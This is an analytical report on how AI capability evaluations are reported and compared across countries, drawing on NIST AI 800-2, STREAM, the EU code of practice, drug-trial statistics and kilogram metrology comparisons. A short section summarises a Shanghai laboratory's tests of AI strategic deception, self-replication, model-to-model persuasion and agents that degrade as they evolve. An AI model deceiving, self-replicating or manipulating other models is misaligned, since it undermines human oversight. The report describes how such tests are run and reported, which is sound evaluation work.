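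Finding the cause of a disagreement takes more openness. In the pilot, the institutes had to share code and read each other's transcripts, which was easy because Llama and the benchmarks were already public. US and Chinese testers could do the same with a downloadable model and a public mathematics test. The logs would contain no secret questions, but they would show how each side prompts a model, which can be sensitive. UK AISI reports that, for more dangerous subjects, Canada's institute has argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding weapons-related and cyber datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

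The agent exercise is a precedent for countries sharing methods without running tests together. The United States is not listed as a participant, but the other members ran Cybench with code that CAISI had published on GitHub. A Chinese institute could run the same code on the same open models and compare its scores with the published ones.

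## Standards for what a test report must state

A laboratory can keep full logs of a test and still publish only a percentage. Readers then cannot tell how many questions the model answered or how often the grader made mistakes. Three public documents from 2025 and 2026 address this problem: the reporting section of NIST AI 800-2, the STREAM standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, and an appendix to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

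### Who wrote the three documents and whom they bind

| | NIST AI 800-2 | STREAM | EU code, Appendix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | CAISI | Eight researchers, mostly at nonprofits and universities | Independent experts |
| Date | January 2026 (draft) | August 2025 | July 2025 |
| Tests covered | Automated benchmarks | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models |
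| Binding? | No | No | Only on companies that sign |

CAISI released its draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. In early December, NIST's list of updates still showed no final version. The list included a new draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

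The draft's reporting stage has three practices, which researchers describe in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026):

- Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. Evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government. The draft names two sources of variation, the model's randomness and the choice of items, which are W and B in the earlier formulas. CAISI also warns that the analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and the test environment.
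- Practice 3.2 covers sharing. Evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as the overall score. CAISI lists the release of transcripts as an "emerging practice".
- Practice 3.3 asks evaluators to qualify their claims, so that readers know the limits of a result.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 reporting criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline, and the interpretation. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version. The information has to be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

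No test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only to human graders and three only to AI graders. Another three apply only if the report compares the model with people, and two only if it does not. At most 23 therefore apply to a test with one kind of grader. The grade covers only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for a bad test if it describes the test clearly.

The EU code has more legal weight because it supports the EU's AI Act, which is binding. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it. The code's safety chapter applies only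 to models with "systemic risk". In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations.

Much of the EU appendix concerns how companies should test. Appendix 3.2, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators. A company can claim an exemption if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

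Companies that sign the code report their results to the EU's AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The AI Office can ask for missing details. STREAM is for outside readers, who usually can't do that, so its longer list makes sense.

### What critics found missing from the NIST draft

CAISI told commenters that it did not plan to publish their feedback, so the public record consists mainly of comments they posted themselves. Without a final version, it is also unclear which criticisms CAISI accepts.

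The Princeton group's main criticism is that the draft focuses on average accuracy and includes too little about reliability. Suppose two AI agents each attempt 100 tasks five times. Agent A solves the same 70 tasks every time, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both average 70%, but agent A solves 70 tasks on all five attempts and agent B solves only about 17 (0.7⁵ is 0.168). A company could avoid giving agent A the 30 tasks it fails, but it would not know when agent B would fail.

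A confidence interval doesn't show this difference and can be misleading. For agent A, all the variation is between tasks, so the between-task variance B is 0.21 and the within-task variance W is zero. The margin for generalized accuracy is 1.96 × √(0.21/100), or 9.0 points. For agent B, all the variation is within tasks, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.21/500), or 4.0 points. The erratic agent has the narrower interval because averaging over repeated attempts reduces the effect of within-task variation.

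The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers want testers to run every task several times, reword the instructions, introduce faults such as time-outs, and ask the agent how confident it is. Reports would give scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety alongside accuracy.

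All this would make testing more expensive. The draft treats the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which is reasonable if the only aim is to estimate average ability, but less so for an agent that will work without supervision. As an inexpensive compromise, testers who have already run several trials could publish the number of successes on each item. The gap also affects other governments' guidance, because the International Network (also known as NAAIMES) refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and the Princeton group's research for advice on agent reliability.

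Eighteen civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), asked for tests of discrimination and for results broken down by characteristics such as race, religion and disability. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on the alliance's own test of language models that recommended houses to buyers. In that test, manual checks of the raw data were needed to find invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The alliance also warned that a company may withdraw an AI judge, which would break any test that depends on it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises the needs of non-technical readers, since insurers and regulators increasingly rely on test results.

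### A merged list of ten fields

The three documents and the comments can be combined into one short list, which the table applies to an invented test of whether a model can read railway timetables.

| Field | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The ability measured and any decision that depends on the result | Answering travel questions from a printed timetable; no decision depends on it |
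| Model version | The exact version and its active safeguards | Model M 2.1, version of March 3, 2026, usual safeguards on |
| Item count | The number of items and any groups among them | 200 questions, two on each of 100 timetables |
| Trials | Attempts per item and the rule for combining them | Five per question, averaged |
| Settings | Prompts, tools, limits and tuning | Temperature 0.7, 4,000-token limit, no tools; prompt attached; tuned on 40 other questions |
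| Grader and error rate | Who or what graded the answers, and its mistakes in each direction | A program; in a check of 100 random answers, it had marked 2 correct answers wrong and no wrong answers correct |
| Baseline | A comparison score and how the testers got it | 30 adults averaged 91% on 40 of the questions, with no time limit; the model scored 86% on the same 40 |
| Interval and method | The score, its interval and the sources of error covered | 84.0%; 95% interval 78.9–89.1% for similar timetables (clustered by timetable) and 82.9–85.1% for these 200 questions |
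| Exclusions | Items or attempts left out or repeated, with reasons | 6 questions removed before testing because checkers disagreed on the answers; 3 attempts repeated after a server failure |
| Known faults | Problems that could change the score or its meaning | All timetables are from one country; 4 were online before the model's training |

Most of the fields come from STREAM, but the merged list is stricter in three places. The first is the uncertainty interval. Under STREAM, evaluators choose how to measure uncertainty and do not have to state which sources of error they included. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text reports a score of 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs. Elsewhere, they give the same score a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, the margin for ten runs would be 5.1 points either way, close to the 5.2 in the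 sample text. The interval therefore seems to cover only variation between runs. Another of their examples describes a test with 48 questions, and the margin for generalizing from that many questions to new ones could be as wide as 14 points either way.

The requirement to report the grader's error rate is also stricter than STREAM's criteria, which a company can meet by reporting the correlation between an AI grader's scores and those of experts. A grader that took ten points off every answer would correlate perfectly with the experts, but every score would be wrong. In the timetable test, the reader learns that the grading program is too harsh and that the true score is probably about two points higher. With only 100 checked answers, the program's error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so grading could matter as much as the choice of questions. If the grader is an AI model, this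 field should also give its exact version, in case its developer withdraws it.

STREAM covers questions that testers leave out, but it has no criterion for attempts that they discard or repeat. Such attempts can matter a great deal when the test computers are faulty, as they sometimes were in the International Network's agent exercise.

The merged list leaves out several STREAM criteria about the decision to release a model, such as forecasts of its future abilities, how long staff had to consider the results, and disagreements among staff. These criteria help readers judge a company's caution, but readers do not need them to understand a score.

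NIST could include such a list in its own templates. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) came out as a first draft in July, and NIST said it would consider input received by September 16. In China, a NIST template could meet the same political obstacle as the Network's guidance. NIST's web page about the renamed center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. A Chinese institute might find it easier to use STREAM.

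### What US developers' reports state and omit

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. System cards are the reports that developers publish with new models, and these three dated from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

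The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long answers about biological risks. Claude Opus 4's card met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Gemini's at most 5 of 19. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory work, but they reported different details:

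| Detail | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Stated | Stated | Omitted |
| Labelled confidence interval | Omitted | Omitted | Stated |
| Example question | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Full elicitation details | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

None of the cards gave both a human baseline and a labelled interval for this test, so readers could not judge whether the gap between the model and human experts could be due to chance. For 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, at least one company met the minimum, so the companies could improve their reports considerably just by copying each other.

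The o3 card shows why the settings field matters. OpenAI stated that it had used a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on that version, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report was published, so OpenAI could not have followed that advice. A reader also needs the item count to judge whether the 9-point gap could be chance. By the earlier sample-size rule, a test needs about 194 questions to detect a gap of that size reliably if the two models' results differ on one question in five.

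OpenAI handled another change better, clearly explaining that it had turned a multiple-choice test called ProtocolQA into one with open-ended answers. Without that explanation, readers might have compared o3's score with scores from the easier multiple-choice version.

The number of questions in a test can be useful to report even when the test is secret. Anthropic's card describes a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. From this number alone, a reader can calculate that the margin of error for similar questions could be as large as 17 percentage points. But the card does not show whether the questions ask for simple facts or complicated planning, which a single example would have made clear.

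The baseline field should also state whether people and the model took the same test. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Gemini's results and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. For the virology test, however, they compared human scores on the harder version with Gemini's scores on the easier one.

These cards are old by late 2026 standards. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had described some of its elicitation for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, including flexible token limits in cyber tests.

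### The Shanghai report

The closest Chinese counterpart is Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which reached version 1.5 on February 15. It is a research institute's report on several risks, not a developer's report on its own product. Its abstract covers the purpose field well, listing five risks (cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication) and describing what is new in this version. Like most abstracts, it gives no item counts, trials, graders or intervals, so readers can't use it to judge whether Chinese reports are more or less complete than American ones.

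STREAM's first version would not apply directly to these tests, because none of the five risks is chemical or biological. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cyberattacks and AI self-improvement would be fairly simple. The merged list already fits any subject, though three of the laboratory's new experiments show where its fields would need extra detail:

- **Persuasion between models.** The laboratory tested whether one language model can persuade another. The model version field would need both models, and a useful baseline would be how often the second model changes its answer without any persuasion.
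- **Agents that change as they work.** The laboratory studied "mis-evolution", in which agents develop problems as they add to their own memory and tools. If an agent remembers earlier tasks, its results are not independent. The interval should then treat each complete run, starting from an empty memory, as one unit.
- **Harder cyber scenarios.** The laboratory made its cyber scenarios more complex. A lower score than in the previous version could therefore mean a harder test rather than a weaker model, unless the testers also ran the new models on the old scenarios.

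### How STREAM handles hazardous details

STREAM has two ways of handling details that are too dangerous to publish, such as how to acquire a biological weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

A company can black out part of an example question. McCaslin and colleagues' sample hides the name of the pathogen and the steps of the answer, but readers can still see the kind of task, the rough length of the answer, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. Publishing one example also does little to help developers train future models on the test.

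If blacking out words isn't enough, the company can leave the detail out of the report without losing marks, provided that it takes these steps:

1. It gives the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute.
2. It confirms in the report that it has done so.
3. The third party makes a statement about the detail, for example that the elicitation followed good practice, and the company includes this in the report.

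Companies may also withhold methods that are commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest this may be one reason none of the three cards fully described its elicitation, and they recommend the same solution. A company could also use safety as an excuse to hide a weak test. The third party's statement guards against this only if that party has enough time and expertise to check the details properly.

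Most of the ten fields would not help an attacker, although some could still be sensitive between rival states. A developer testing for biological risks could publish the item count, trials, grader error rate and interval in full, and use third-party statements only for prompts, example questions and some known faults.

The United States and China would have difficulty finding a third party that both trust. Readers in Beijing might give little weight to a statement from CAISI, as might readers in Washington to one from CAICT. A first exchange of reports would avoid this problem if it covered a subject like railway timetables, for which both sides could publish every field of the report.

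## Statistical rules shared by US and Chinese drug regulators

The United States and China share statistical rules for testing medicines, although they have no shared rules for reporting AI tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) both belong to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on technical requirements. ICH's guideline on statistics, E9, covers many of the problems that AI testers face, such as how large a test should be and which result should count.

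### How China came to use the ICH rules

ICH began in 1990 as a project of regulators and drug companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. According to *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials (ICH E9)* (Lewis, 1999), the ICH steering committee decided in 1995 to add a guideline on statistics, based on an existing European one. ICH finished the guideline, E9, in 1998 without China's participation.

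China's regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 2017, during a wider overhaul that Bollyky (2026) described in testimony to Congress. China cracked down on falsified trial data, and in 2015 it allowed foreign companies to run international trials partly in China. Starting in 2018, it cut the time needed to approve a new trial from years to months, and then to weeks.

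The NMPA was already a member of ICH in November 2019, when ICH's regulators adopted E9(R1), an addendum to E9 titled *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). ICH can only recommend a guideline, so each regulator then has to issue it in its own jurisdiction. The FDA published its edition, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), in May 2021, and the NMPA also applies the addendum.

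### What E9 and its addendum settle

Under E9, a company names its main outcome before the trial. Otherwise it could measure many outcomes and report the best one. If a drug does nothing and the company tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Preregistration would prevent the same problem in AI tests.

Looking at the data early causes a similar problem. A company that checks its results at five evenly spaced points and stops if any check passes the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of declaring a useless drug effective. Companies therefore plan these checks in advance and use stricter thresholds.

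The sample-size rule for comparing two AI models also works for drug trials, with d again the smallest difference to detect. Because the two groups contain different patients, the variance v becomes 2s², where s is the standard deviation of patients' results:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s²/d²

In a trial of a diabetes drug that lowers HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar given as a percentage, detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes 63 patients per group if the standard deviation, s, is 1 point. Detecting 0.3 points takes 175. E9 asks companies to state the assumptions behind these sample sizes.

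No single method of handling missing data works for every trial. If patients drop out because a drug makes them ill, the remaining patients look healthier than the whole group would. Under E9, companies should plan how they will handle missing data and check how much the result depends on their method.

The addendum requires companies to define the exact quantity they want to estimate, which ICH calls the estimand. The definition covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome and the way of comparing the groups. It also covers "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and affect the outcome or its meaning.

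In trials of dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug, some patients needed extra "rescue" medication (Fletcher, 2015). The company wanted to know the effect of the original treatment, so it counted measurements taken after rescue as missing and replaced them with each patient's last value before rescue.

A hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group illustrates how much this choice can matter. On the new drug, 90 patients do not take rescue medication, and their HbA1c falls by an average of 0.9 points. On placebo, 60 do not take it, and their HbA1c falls by an average of 0.4 points. The remaining patients in both groups have no change in HbA1c until they take rescue medication, and then it falls by 0.8 points by week 24.

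| Measurement used | Average fall, new drug | Average fall, placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value before any rescue | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Value at week 24, with or without rescue | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The first difference roughly estimates what the drug does by itself. The second shows what happens to patients whose doctors prescribe it and add other medicines when necessary. Both calculations are correct answers to different questions, as are benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. AI testers face a similar choice when a server fails during an attempt.

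Companies should also report how many intercurrent events occurred in each group and when, according to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*. The addendum still left some questions of interpretation six years after ICH adopted it, when industry statisticians listed points that needed clarification (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*).

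### Why companies could keep their manufacturing secrets

ACTA's *ICH Guideline Training Part 1* (2020) shows that ICH sorts its guidelines into quality, safety, efficacy and topics that cut across all three. Manufacturing falls under quality, and E9 falls under efficacy. The sample-size formula uses the spread of patients' results and the smallest difference of interest, so it is the same for a pill and for an antibody grown in living cells.

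Companies must disclose how they make a drug, but they do so confidentially, to each regulator they ask for approval. The regulators could therefore agree on E9 without seeing any company's files. A competitor may be able to infer from a published sample size how large an effect the company expects, but this doesn't help the competitor copy the drug.

### What each side gained

China has become a major location for clinical trials. Fewer than 8% of the world's trials took place there in 2010, but by 2020 it had overtaken the United States in trials registered per year, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. Chinese companies are also selling more rights to their drugs abroad. By mid-September 2026, the year's overseas licensing deals were worth over $120 billion, up 36% from a year earlier, according to NMPA figures in People's Daily Online's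 *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026). Just over $10 billion of this was upfront payments.

American companies gained trial sites and faster access to a large market. In August 2018, the FDA gave full approval to Merck's drug Keytruda, combined with chemotherapy, for a common type of lung cancer. China approved the same combination seven months later. American patients can also benefit from Chinese drugs. In July 2025, the FDA approved sunvozertinib, a lung cancer drug from Shanghai, but *As Politicians Argue About China, US Patients Find Cutting-Edge Treatment There* (Allen, 2026) reported that it was still not on sale in the United States in mid-October 2026.

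None of these figures isolates the effect of E9, or even of ICH membership, because China's faster approvals and lower costs would have attracted trials anyway. Common rules probably helped by letting a company plan one trial for several regulators.

### The sintilimab decision

The Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly asked the FDA to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug similar to Keytruda. The application tested how much common rules would help a drug win US approval with trial evidence only from China. That evidence came from ORIENT-11, in which 397 lung cancer patients in China received chemotherapy with either sintilimab or a placebo.

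In the trial's main result, the median time until the cancer grew or the patient died was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months without it. The hazard ratio was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.64), which means these events happened at about half the rate in the sintilimab group. Because this was an early look at the data, the companies had set a strict threshold of about 0.02 for the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the drug did nothing. The p-value was below 0.0001. In *FDA Opening Remarks*, Singh (2022) told the agency's advisory committee that the trial's design and statistical assumptions closely resembled those of landmark trials.

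On February 10, 2022, the committee nevertheless voted 14–1 that, before making a decision, the FDA should require the companies to run further trials showing that the results applied to American patients and medical care, as Healio's *FDA committee calls for more research into lung cancer therapy* (2022) reported. The FDA and the committee's members had several objections.

ORIENT-11 enrolled its first patient three days after the FDA gave full approval to Keytruda with chemotherapy, a combination that had already helped patients live longer. The trial compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone, so it could not show whether the drug was better or worse than what American patients were already getting. Standard treatment in the two countries differed in 2018, although the companies argued that medical practice was similar.

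The companies had planned to test how long the cancer took to grow, but not how long patients survived. They later analyzed survival in several ways, but they had never fixed the number of deaths that would trigger the final analysis. Without that number, nobody could calculate what share of the planned data an early analysis contained, or how strict its threshold should be. The FDA therefore treated the survival results only as a reason for further study. Eventually, 47% of the placebo group switched to sintilimab, an intercurrent event that could hide a survival benefit. The FDA replied that similar drugs had shown such a benefit despite switching.

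The patients' median age was 61, compared with about 70 for US patients with this cancer, and 76% were men, compared with about half of US patients. About 69% had taken at least one herbal medicine, with unknown effects. The companies' modeling suggested that the drug behaves similarly in Chinese and white patients' bodies, but the companies had data from only 39 US patients, none of whom had lung cancer.

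The ORIENT-11 consent form did not mention Keytruda even after China approved it for these patients. FDA inspectors had previously visited only 10 of the trial's 48 sites. The agency also cited a 2016 report that 80% of Chinese trial data were "fraudulent or substandard", but the report predates both ORIENT-11 and China's entry into ICH, so it is weak evidence about this trial.

| Objection | Could common statistical rules have met it? |
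|---|---|
| Comparison with chemotherapy alone | No. Doctors and regulators decide which treatment is the current standard. |
| No planned test of survival | In part. E9 covers how to plan the test, but each regulator decides which outcome it requires. |
| Only Chinese patients | No. A larger trial in China would have given a more precise answer about Chinese patients. |
| Outdated consent form | No. This is a matter of research ethics. |
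| Few inspections | No. A correct analysis of false data still gives a false result. |

Common rules let the FDA check how the companies had calculated their result, but did not guarantee that the agency would find the data trustworthy or relevant to Americans. Another ICH guideline, E17, addresses some of these concerns by encouraging companies to run one trial in several regions and consult regulators while planning it. The companies did not meet the FDA about ORIENT-11 until April 2020, when they already had results.

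Later in 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab and asked for data from US patients, according to Pharmcube's *US Regulatory Tightening*. The companies had offered a 150-patient study in the United States, Europe and China, but it would have compared two doses of sintilimab. The FDA wanted a study that compared sintilimab with an approved drug of the same type and used survival as the outcome.

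### US acceptance of Chinese trial data in 2026

The FDA still accepts Chinese data, but political pressure against it is growing. At the end of April 2026, a House committee approved a non-binding report calling for the agency to stop considering Chinese data in applications to begin US trials. BioCentury's *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026) described the language as unlikely to survive. In August, after reports of three deaths in Chinese gene therapy trials, two members of Congress urged the FDA to reject data from any Chinese site it had not recently audited.

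Four senior FDA officials responded on September 2 with an editorial about foreign trials in general. They wrote that companies should treat a lack of inspection access as "a material factor in their regulatory strategy", and denied that this was protectionism. The editorial created no new requirements, according to *The FDA Just Signaled It Will Throw Out Foreign Trial Data* (The FDA Group, 2026). The FDA has also added inspectors at its China office.

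The most important recent case is ivonescimab, a cancer drug that the Chinese company Akeso invented and developed with Summit Therapeutics of Miami. On November 15 the FDA rejected it for one form of lung cancer. The drug had delayed the disease's progression by more than two months, but the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*).

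Unlike ORIENT-11, this trial included Western patients. Longer follow-up gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.76 in both Asian and Western patients, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (2026), an automated summary of Summit's filing. But the planned survival analysis had not reached statistical significance, and the longer follow-up was not part of the original plan. The FDA's stated objection was therefore to the strength of the evidence, not its country of origin.

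Two weeks later, Summit announced results from a global trial in another group of lung cancer patients. This time the comparison was with Keytruda and chemotherapy, the kind the FDA had wanted for sintilimab. Ivonescimab delayed the disease's progression for longer, but it is not yet clear whether the drug extends survival (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*).

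### How AI testing differs

Drug regulators can inspect trial sites and compare a company's data with hospital records, though this power has limits in practice. US government auditors counted only 46 FDA inspections of Chinese trial sites between October 2011 and March 2023, and in November 2026 a House committee publicized a case in which the agency could not inspect a site at a Chinese military hospital (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital*). But the FDA can refuse to approve a drug if it cannot check the data, so companies have a strong reason to cooperate. CAISI has no such power over American or Chinese developers.

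AI tests can be easier to repeat than drug trials. The FDA could not repeat ORIENT-11 without recruiting hundreds more patients, but a US laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model and repeat a published test itself, though it cannot do this if the developer keeps the model private.

A drug stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, and regulators review significant changes to how a company makes it. An AI developer can change a model's weights, safeguards or tools the day after a test, and a hosting company can quantize the model, so a test result applies only to the version and setup tested. Open-weight models come closest to drugs in this respect, because two laboratories can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that they have the same file. However, anyone who downloads the file can modify it before using it.

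## How national measurement institutes compare results

NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology (NIM) already measure the same physical quantities, such as mass, and publish their results side by side to check whether they agree. Each is its country's national metrology institute, which maintains the reference standards for units of measurement. Unlike the shared rules for drug trials, these comparisons are designed to show whether two laboratories get the same answer.

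### The 1999 recognition arrangement

A country that imports machine parts needs to know whether a kilogram measured abroad matches its own. On October 14, 1999, the directors of 38 national metrology institutes signed an arrangement to recognize each other's measurements, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2015), an intergovernmental body near Paris. By January 2021, the arrangement covered 258 institutes (BIPM, *Revised CIPM MRA documents*, 2021).

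*Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) sets out a two-part arrangement between national measurement institutes. It comes from the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Under the first part, institutes recognize how closely their national standards agree. Under the second, they also accept each other's calibration certificates. An institute can join the first part without joining the second.

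The arrangement has no binding effect in national or international law. It covers the institutes that sign it, but not necessarily other agencies in their countries. Directors need approval from their authorities to sign, and they can withdraw with six months' notice. Similar terms could suit AI testers, who often have technical expertise but little authority.

The evidence for recognition comes from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same quantity. BIPM publishes each institute's value and uncertainty in a database that NIST designed. If an institute's result differs significantly from the reference value and nobody can resolve the difference, this is noted in the database. The institute must then either withdraw the affected service or state a larger uncertainty for it.

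### How the GUM calculates uncertainty

Institutes can compare results only if they calculate uncertainty in the same way. NIST and NIM both follow the "Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement", or GUM, published as JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). JCGM is a joint committee of eight international organizations. The GUM's method has five steps:

1. List the sources of error and work out how each affects the result.
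2. Estimate the size of each as a standard uncertainty. Some estimates come from the spread of repeated measurements, and others from information such as calibration certificates or past experience.
3. Combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root, with a correction for errors that are related to each other.
4. Multiply the combined figure by a coverage factor, k, to get the expanded uncertainty. With k = 2, the range around the result usually has a confidence level of about 95%.
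5. Report the result with its expanded uncertainty and the value of k.

For example, BIPM listed four sources of error when it compared 1 kg objects with a reference object in a vacuum. The figures are in micrograms (µg), or millionths of a gram:

| Source of error | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Position in the weighing machine | 1.0 µg |
| Center of gravity of the object | 0.2 µg |
| Random variation between weighings | 0.5 µg |
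| Change in the reference object | 1.0 µg |
| Combined | 1.5 µg |

The squares add up to 2.29, and the square root of that is 1.5. The expanded uncertainty is therefore 3 µg.

An AI tester could make a similar list that includes the choice of items, the variation between trials, the grader and the wording of the prompt. In the second step, a tester with only one grader could estimate that grader's error from earlier studies and include it in the total.

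### The kilogram comparison

Until 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the kilogram. The current definition uses a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, so any institute with suitable equipment can determine the mass of an object independently. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the third comparison of such measurements.

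Ten institutes took part. NIST used a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, and NIM used a variant called a joule balance. Three other institutes, including Taiwan's, used the properties of very pure silicon spheres. To join, an institute needed a standard uncertainty below 200 µg and a peer-reviewed description of its experiment, with a detailed list of errors.

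NIM measured two 1 kg cylinders between October and December 2024, and NIST measured two others in January and February 2025. The institutes then sent them to BIPM, which weighed all four together on March 5 and 6. Each institute checked its cylinders before and after the trip so BIPM could correct for any change in mass.

NIM and NIST had measured different cylinders, so BIPM compared each institute's value with its own value for the same cylinder. After the correction, NIM's value for its cylinder number 110 was 21.0 µg above 1 kg. BIPM's value was 53.2 µg above, so NIM's result was −32.2 µg. NIST's result is the average for its two cylinders:

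| | NIM | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from BIPM's value | −32.2 µg | −15.0 µg |
| Standard uncertainty | 29.3 µg | 13.5 µg |
| Expanded uncertainty (k = 2) | 58.6 µg | 27.0 µg |

The two results are 17.2 µg apart, or about 17 billionths of a kilogram.

### The test of agreement

To decide whether two results, a and b, agree, metrologists divide the difference by its expanded uncertainty:

E = (a − b)/√(U(a)² + U(b)²)

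U(a) and U(b) are the expanded uncertainties of the two results. If E is above 1 or below −1, the results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. For NIM and NIST, the difference is −17.2 µg and the square root is 64.5 µg, so E is −0.27 and the results agree. They also agreed in the two earlier comparisons, where E is about −0.1 using the figures in BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2019* and at most about 0.2 using those in BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2021*.

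Even if both laboratories work correctly, E will fall outside this range about 5% of the time. Guidelines from CCPR, the international committee for light measurements, therefore allow up to one result in 20 to exceed its limit by chance, provided there is no obvious pattern. In the kilogram comparison, Canada's result was 20.2 µg from the reference value (a weighted average of the institutes' results), with an expanded uncertainty of 19.8 µg. One such result among ten institutes is unsurprising, and the results as a whole passed a separate consistency test.

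A laboratory can also pass the test by stating a very large uncertainty. If two AI testers reported scores of 70% and 50%, each plus or minus 20 percentage points, E would be only 0.7, but the results would be too imprecise to be useful. Testers should therefore agree on a maximum uncertainty before they start, as the kilogram institutes did.

NIM's second cylinder, B22, failed the test. NIM's value for it was 162.9 µg above BIPM's, which gives an E of 2.3 against NIST's result. NIM rechecked its results and found no mistake. The cylinder may have lost about 195 µg after NIM measured it on the joule balance, but nobody could confirm this. BIPM and NIM agreed to leave B22 out of the final calculation, although the report still includes its figures.

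Leaving out a result because it looks wrong can make agreement seem better than it is, so publishing the rejected figures was important. The second cylinder was also useful, because if NIM had sent only B22, its balance would have looked faulty. AI testers could similarly compare two or more models to help them tell a problem with one model's setup from a general difference in procedure.

Sometimes an institute finds the cause of a disagreement. In the previous comparison, Canada's and Germany's results were 50 µg apart, which gives an E of about 1.4. The German institute later found that its analysis of X-ray measurements had underestimated the surface layer on its silicon spheres. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the spheres' mass. In the new comparison, the gap was 28 µg and E was about 0.8.
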